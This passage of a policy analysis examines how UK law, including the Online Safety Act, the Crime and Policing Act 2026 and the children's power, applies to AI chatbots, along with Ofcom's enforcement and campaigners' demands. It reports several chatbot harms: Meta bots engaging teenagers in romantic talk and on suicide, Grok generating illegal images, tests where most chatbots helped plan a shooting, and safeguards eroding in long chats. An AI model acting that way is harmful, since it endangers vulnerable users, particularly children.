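But Burrows had asked Ofcom to identify the loopholes and advise on closing them, which does not require it to make law. Ofcom is the body best placed to notice where the Act fails. Companies are likely to have lawyers who can find the gaps anyway, so Ofcom's silence is more likely to mislead parents and MPs. Ofcom's conduct also supports Burrows. Bunting offered to work with the government and Parliament to build on the legislation, and nearly eight months later Ofcom published a plain list of the conditions under which a chatbot falls outside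 the Act, which nothing suggests it could not have done in April.

That list settled most of the question of scope but did not address intent. In February 2026, Samaritans was still asking the government to publish which chatbots the Act did not cover and why, and asking Ofcom for dedicated guidance on how the duties apply to those it did. Ofcom's December page had answered the first request in general terms, without naming products, but the request for guidance remained reasonable.

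### The letter about Meta's chatbots

Burrows also complains that Ofcom does not use the powers it has. On 5 September 2025 he wrote to its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, asking her to consider investigating Meta. He sent the letter, *Meta's AI products and compliance with the Online Safety Act* (2025), after Meta announced interim changes to its chatbots following the Reuters investigation. Media reports suggested that Meta would stop training the chatbots to talk to teenagers about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, or to have potentially inappropriate romantic and sexual conversations with them.

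Section 11 of the Act required Meta to complete a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to children by 24 July. Several weeks later, the company was still applying chatbot policies that it would soon call a mistake. Burrows argued in the letter that a proper assessment would have identified the risks Meta was "now rushing to close", so there was a prima facie case that it had broken the law.

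This was a good reason to ask questions, but it was far from proof, because the letter inferred the contents of Meta's assessment from the company's later actions. Meta might have identified the risk but underrated it, or identified it and done nothing, which could breach a different duty.

The allegation also faces a legal problem. Taylor Wessing's lawyers accept that a platform's risk assessment may have to consider the existence of its chatbot, but they note that the assessment concerns risks from user-generated content, which probably excludes the output of Meta's own bots. The allegation is easier to sustain for bots that users made, or for replies that other users could see. For Meta's own bots in private chats, it depends on the point that Burrows had called unclear in April.

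Burrows' two complaints are still compatible. If the Act covered Meta's bots, Ofcom should have investigated, and if the Act did not cover them, Ofcom should have said so. A formal investigation would have forced Ofcom to take a position on whether the Act applied.

Ofcom does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter. De Wolfe's report for LBC, *Molly Rose Foundation flags Meta's 'astounding' failure to protect children*, includes a Meta statement about private accounts and message limits for teenagers on Instagram, but the statement did not address the chatbots. Ofcom and Meta had both answered a different letter that June, in which the foundation and others raised concerns about Meta automating its risk assessments. *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern* (Figueiredo, 2025) reports that Meta denied that AI made decisions about risk, and that Ofcom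 said it was reviewing the concerns.

The contents of Meta's assessment remain confidential. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a February reply to a member of the public, explains that the law prevents the regulator from disclosing what it learns about a business in its regulatory work. The reply confirms that Ofcom had not penalised Meta for failing to complete a children's risk assessment, but leaves open whether the assessment was any good, which is what Burrows had asked.

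His letter also pointed out that none of Ofcom's 40 or more investigations had targeted a large service, though he accepted there might be good operational reasons. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) took the criticism further in December, drawing on Ofcom's own review of the first year. No platform had rated itself high-risk for suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content, and only one of 69 illegal content assessments rated the risk of suicide offences as high. Ofcom had asked 11 platforms to revisit their assessments and five to reconsider their risk ratings, but had taken no enforcement action over them. The foundation called these ratings "simply not credible" and objected to Ofcom's reliance on private discussions with companies.

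Such discussions can get results faster than a contested investigation, but Ofcom soon stopped relying on them alone. It opened its investigation into X over Grok in January 2026, and Ofcom (2026) reported that enforcement action had led Snapchat to improve its risk assessment.

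## The call for new legislation and what Parliament did

On 16 February 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to close a "legal loophole" and make every chatbot provider follow the Act's illegal content duties. Less than two weeks earlier, Ofcom had said it could not investigate how the standalone Grok app created illegal images. According to the UK government's *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"*, ministers would amend the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. They would also consult on restricting children's use of chatbots and use a second bill to give themselves the power to act quickly on the results.

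In the same press release, Burrows strongly welcomed the plan. He said families could see safety improvements "within months", including action against high-risk chatbots. But he called the announcement a "downpayment" and asked Starmer to commit to a new Online Safety Act that would make product safety and children's wellbeing "the cost of doing business in the UK".

That spring, there were three competing remedies. Ministers wanted to extend duties that already applied to social media and search engines. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who founded the children's digital rights charity 5Rights, wanted to make it a crime to supply a dangerous chatbot. Burrows accepted the government's plan as a start but wanted a new law based on product safety. In other industries, this approach holds manufacturers responsible for how their products behave, whether or not anyone commits a crime with them.

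On 2 March, two ministers conceded the gap that Burrows had asked Ofcom to spell out. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), they told the opposition peer that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI. They explained that it did not regulate services that answered only from their underlying model and had no way to share content.

### The attempt to make supply a crime

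Kidron tabled amendments to the Bill, and the Lords approved them on 18 March, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* reproduces the amendment on terrorism and national security, which would have made it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to create or supply a chatbot that produced language promoting terrorism or real-world violence, or that encouraged activity threatening public safety. It would also have been an offence to supply a chatbot without assessing the risk of such content, or to find the risk and release the chatbot without trying to reduce it.

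Kidron told peers that a family whose child had been "entrapped" by a chatbot had nowhere to turn. She said Ofcom did not have to take up individual complaints, and the police had nobody to pursue because they did not treat a chatbot as a person. Megan Garcia had come to Parliament on 5 March to talk about her son's death. Kidron also cited tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan a shooting. She said 45 expert organisations supported her amendments but did not name them, so it is unclear from the debate whether the Molly Rose Foundation was among them.

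A supply offence avoids the difficulty of deciding whose intention lies behind a chatbot's words, because the crime is putting the product on the market. But the main offence was very broad, since the amendment did not require the supplier to have known or intended anything and set no threshold for how often a chatbot had to produce the content. A persistent user can probably get most general-purpose chatbots to write a paragraph praising an attack, and a thriller writer might have a good reason to want one. On a literal reading, the supplier would then be guilty of the offence. The risk-assessment offences are easier to defend because a careful company could comply with them.

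The government opposed the amendments when the Bill returned to the Commons in April. It preferred a power to make regulations, which a minister said would "remove any ambiguity" about services like Grok and allow time to consult experts. It offered to report to Parliament on its progress by the end of the year in place of one of Kidron's amendments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Back in the Lords, Kidron complained that she had met "process, not action" and asked peers to insist on her version. Lord Hanson replied that the two sides shared an objective but disagreed about the most effective and enforceable way to reach it, according to Parallel Parliament.

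The final Act, which became law on 29 April, includes both the government's power and its promise of a report. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 intimate image abuse and AI risks* says the Act also created an offence of making or supplying chatbots that generate prohibited content, but this seems to be a confusion with either the Lords amendments or narrower offences. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* lists new offences aimed at AI generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material. In June, RPC was still calling the chatbot offence a proposal. Parliament was willing to criminalise the supply of tools that have hardly any lawful use, but not of general-purpose chatbots that might generate prohibited content.

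### What the section 216A power reaches

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The new section allows ministers to amend that Act by regulations, a form of secondary legislation, to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. Section 248 came into force at once, but it places no duty on chatbot providers.

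The power covers any internet service that can generate AI content, even if little of its content is AI-generated, so it clearly covers one-to-one chatbots. Ministers can give these services the same illegal content duties that user-to-user and search services already have. They can also require the services to report child sexual abuse material and pay fees to Ofcom, and let Ofcom fine them. A duty that covers only priority offences on social media could cover every kind of illegal content on an AI service, which would make the regulations stricter than the existing law in that respect.

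Section 216A partly answers the objection that the Act's takedown and complaints measures suit social media better than chatbots. It lets ministers impose duties "corresponding or similar" to the existing ones and set different rules for different kinds of service, so they could require testing before release instead of takedown afterwards. They can also amend any provision that mentions a bot, so they could specify whose intention counts when a chatbot writes something. If they copied the existing duties unchanged, that problem would spread to more services.

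This flexibility also means that Parliament has decided very little. Kidron pointed out that the power does not define a chatbot. She said officials had told her they had drafted it as widely as possible, intended to narrow it later, and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* highlighted the breadth of a power to amend any provision of the Act. Lawyers call such a power a Henry VIII clause because it lets ministers change an Act of Parliament without passing another one.

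Kidron told the Lords that the proposal gave one person in one department "absolute power" over the results of years of debate. That is an exaggeration, because ministers can use the power only for its two stated purposes, they cannot change the Act's definition of harm, and both Houses must approve the regulations. But Parliament can only accept or reject regulations, not amend them, so peers who liked most of a proposal would have to accept the rest too. In its defence, the government argued in February that it could not wait years for a new Act of Parliament every time technology changed.

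The changes also make the law more complex. A single companion app could be subject to the original Act if it lets users share characters, new duties under section 216A for its private replies, separate rules on children's access, and medical device law if it claims to treat depression. A large company can pay lawyers to work this out, but parents will probably find the law harder to follow than when Burrows first complained that it was unclear.

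### Harmful material that is not illegal

Section 216A deals only with illegal content and crime, which is its most serious limit for a suicide prevention charity. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) warns that chatbots can produce dangerous material that is not illegal, such as content encouraging self-harm or suicide. Most of the relevant offences depend on a person's intent, so words that would be criminal coming from a malicious stranger may be legal coming from a chatbot. The power to deal with crime adds little here, because a suicidal person who asks a chatbot for encouragement is not committing an offence.

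Whether children have more protection than adults depends on the product. A chatbot that is in scope because it searches the web already has children's safety duties, which cover legal material about suicide. A one-to-one chatbot that ministers bring into scope under section 216A would have duties about illegal content only.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) played down this difference in July. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), its response to the consultation on children, says the Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most. This is probably right about the services, though it is uncertain how much of a search chatbot's output the duties cover. The most popular chatbots are also not necessarily the most dangerous. A lonely teenager may be at greater risk from a little-known companion app than from the chatbot the whole class uses for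 homework.

The second law, the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, can fill part of the gap. It adds section 214A to the Online Safety Act, which lets ministers require internet services to prevent or restrict access by children below a chosen age. The purpose is to protect them from "a risk of harm (including harm presented by content)", which need not involve anything illegal. Ministers can restrict a whole service or particular features, and can limit when or for how long children use them.

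Section 214A therefore covers harms that section 216A does not, but mainly by controlling who can use a product and when. It does not create a general duty to make a chatbot's answers safe, and it does not protect adults.

### The plans for under-18s

Ministers set out how they would use the children's power in two stages. On 15 June they announced a ban on social media companies serving under-16s. The ban does not cover chatbots in general. According to DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the progress statement published that day, under-18s will lose access to chatbots whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships. Anyone will still be able to use a general-purpose chatbot, but users will have to prove they are over 18 to use features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

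In July ministers added compulsory breaks for under-18s who use chatbots, with an exemption for chatbots typically used in business or customer service. An expert panel will help decide how long and how frequent the breaks should be. The government also promised action on chatbots that give harmful mental health advice, and said it might ban children from certain services if other measures were not enough.

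The consultation behind these plans drew more than 116,000 responses. In its main survey, 80% of respondents thought chatbots that mimic friendship carried particular risks. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure is a better guide to the strength of concern than to overall public opinion, and it does not measure harm. DSIT called the evidence on children's development and critical thinking inconclusive.

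The consultation also produced reasons for not banning children from chatbots altogether. A 15-year-old with dyslexia said that without one she would struggle and "knock myself down a bit". A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons wanted more research and urged ministers to treat romantic chatbots differently from general-purpose tools with educational benefits. The June plan largely makes that distinction. But general-purpose chatbots can become companions too, and a rule based on a service's main purpose gives companies a reason to describe that purpose in a way that avoids the rule.

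The idea of compulsory breaks comes from the debate about screen time and may not suit chatbots. Samaritans has warned that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and breaks might help with that. But they might also cut off a child in the middle of a crisis, or lead the child to switch to another chatbot that has not yet required a break. Much will depend on whether the regulations let a chatbot finish directing someone to help before it stops.

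### The position in December 2026

As of early December, the government does not appear to have published any regulations under section 216A, or the report it promised in place of Kidron's amendment. Under section 249 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the report is due by 31 December, but ministers need not produce it if they put draft regulations before Parliament first. June's progress statement does not count as this report, because it concerned the children's power.

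In the meantime, the government has worked on other areas of online safety. On 8 September Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, promised primary legislation to make technology companies build protections against nude images into children's devices. Her opening statement, in Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), did not mention chatbots. On 16 November Ian Murray, the online safety minister, laid new and amended Ofcom codes before Parliament. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) says the codes recommend measures such as technology to detect child sexual abuse images. The codes apply to user-to-user and search services, so they do not cover any chatbots that were not already covered.

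The first regulations under the children's power will cover social media. They are due before the end of the year and should take effect in spring 2027, according to DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026). The chatbot rules for under-18s will come in a later set, which DSIT promised in July to introduce within a year.

The Act therefore places no more duties on one-to-one chatbots than it did when Burrows spoke of improvements "within months". Parliament passed the power about ten weeks after Starmer announced it, but ministers have been slower to use it.

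### The case for a new Act

The Molly Rose Foundation argues that the Act is structurally weak, and that adding chatbots to it would therefore extend a system that already fails children. In its two surveys of school pupils, 49% of girls had encountered high-risk content on social media in a single week before the children's safety duties took effect in July 2025, and 47% had afterwards.

A fall of two percentage points is small enough to be chance, and it is not the improvement the duties' supporters had hoped for. On 3 November 2026 Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, cited an Ofcom report that also found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties began.

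Neither finding concerns chatbots, and neither shows that the Act's structure is at fault, since weak enforcement or slow compliance would produce the same numbers. The foundation itself complained that Ofcom had accepted poor risk assessments, which suggests weak enforcement. A new Act might do no better if the same regulator remained reluctant to penalise companies.

Kidron similarly criticised the government's plan for adding duties to a system already lacking "speed and effective enforcement". In March she told peers that enforcement of the Act had so far led to one fine, of £55,000. In June the government department DSIT counted more than 100 investigations and over £4 million in fines, which is still a small sum compared with the revenue of the biggest technology companies.

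The argument for a product safety law is stronger for chatbots than for social media. The existing Act mostly regulates the content a service carries, which does little for a child who comes to rely on a chatbot instead of friends. Such a law could require a company to test for this dependence and reduce it before release. Compulsory breaks are an attempt to deal with the same problem one feature at a time.

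It is difficult to decide what counts as safe for a chatbot and to test it against a standard, because it gives different answers to different people and may change with the next update. Burrows' February statement set out the principle but did not say how a new Act would define or test safety. In June, DSIT recorded that some unnamed groups had asked for stronger safety-by-design principles, risk-based duties on chatbots and more independent leadership on online safety. It said only that it would return to some of these concerns in future.

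A new Act would also take time. Kendall complained that the present Act had taken eight years to get this far, which is an argument for regulations in the meantime. Burrows' word "downpayment" suggests that he also saw the regulations as an interim measure. The risk for him is that ministers treat them as a substitute for a new Act.
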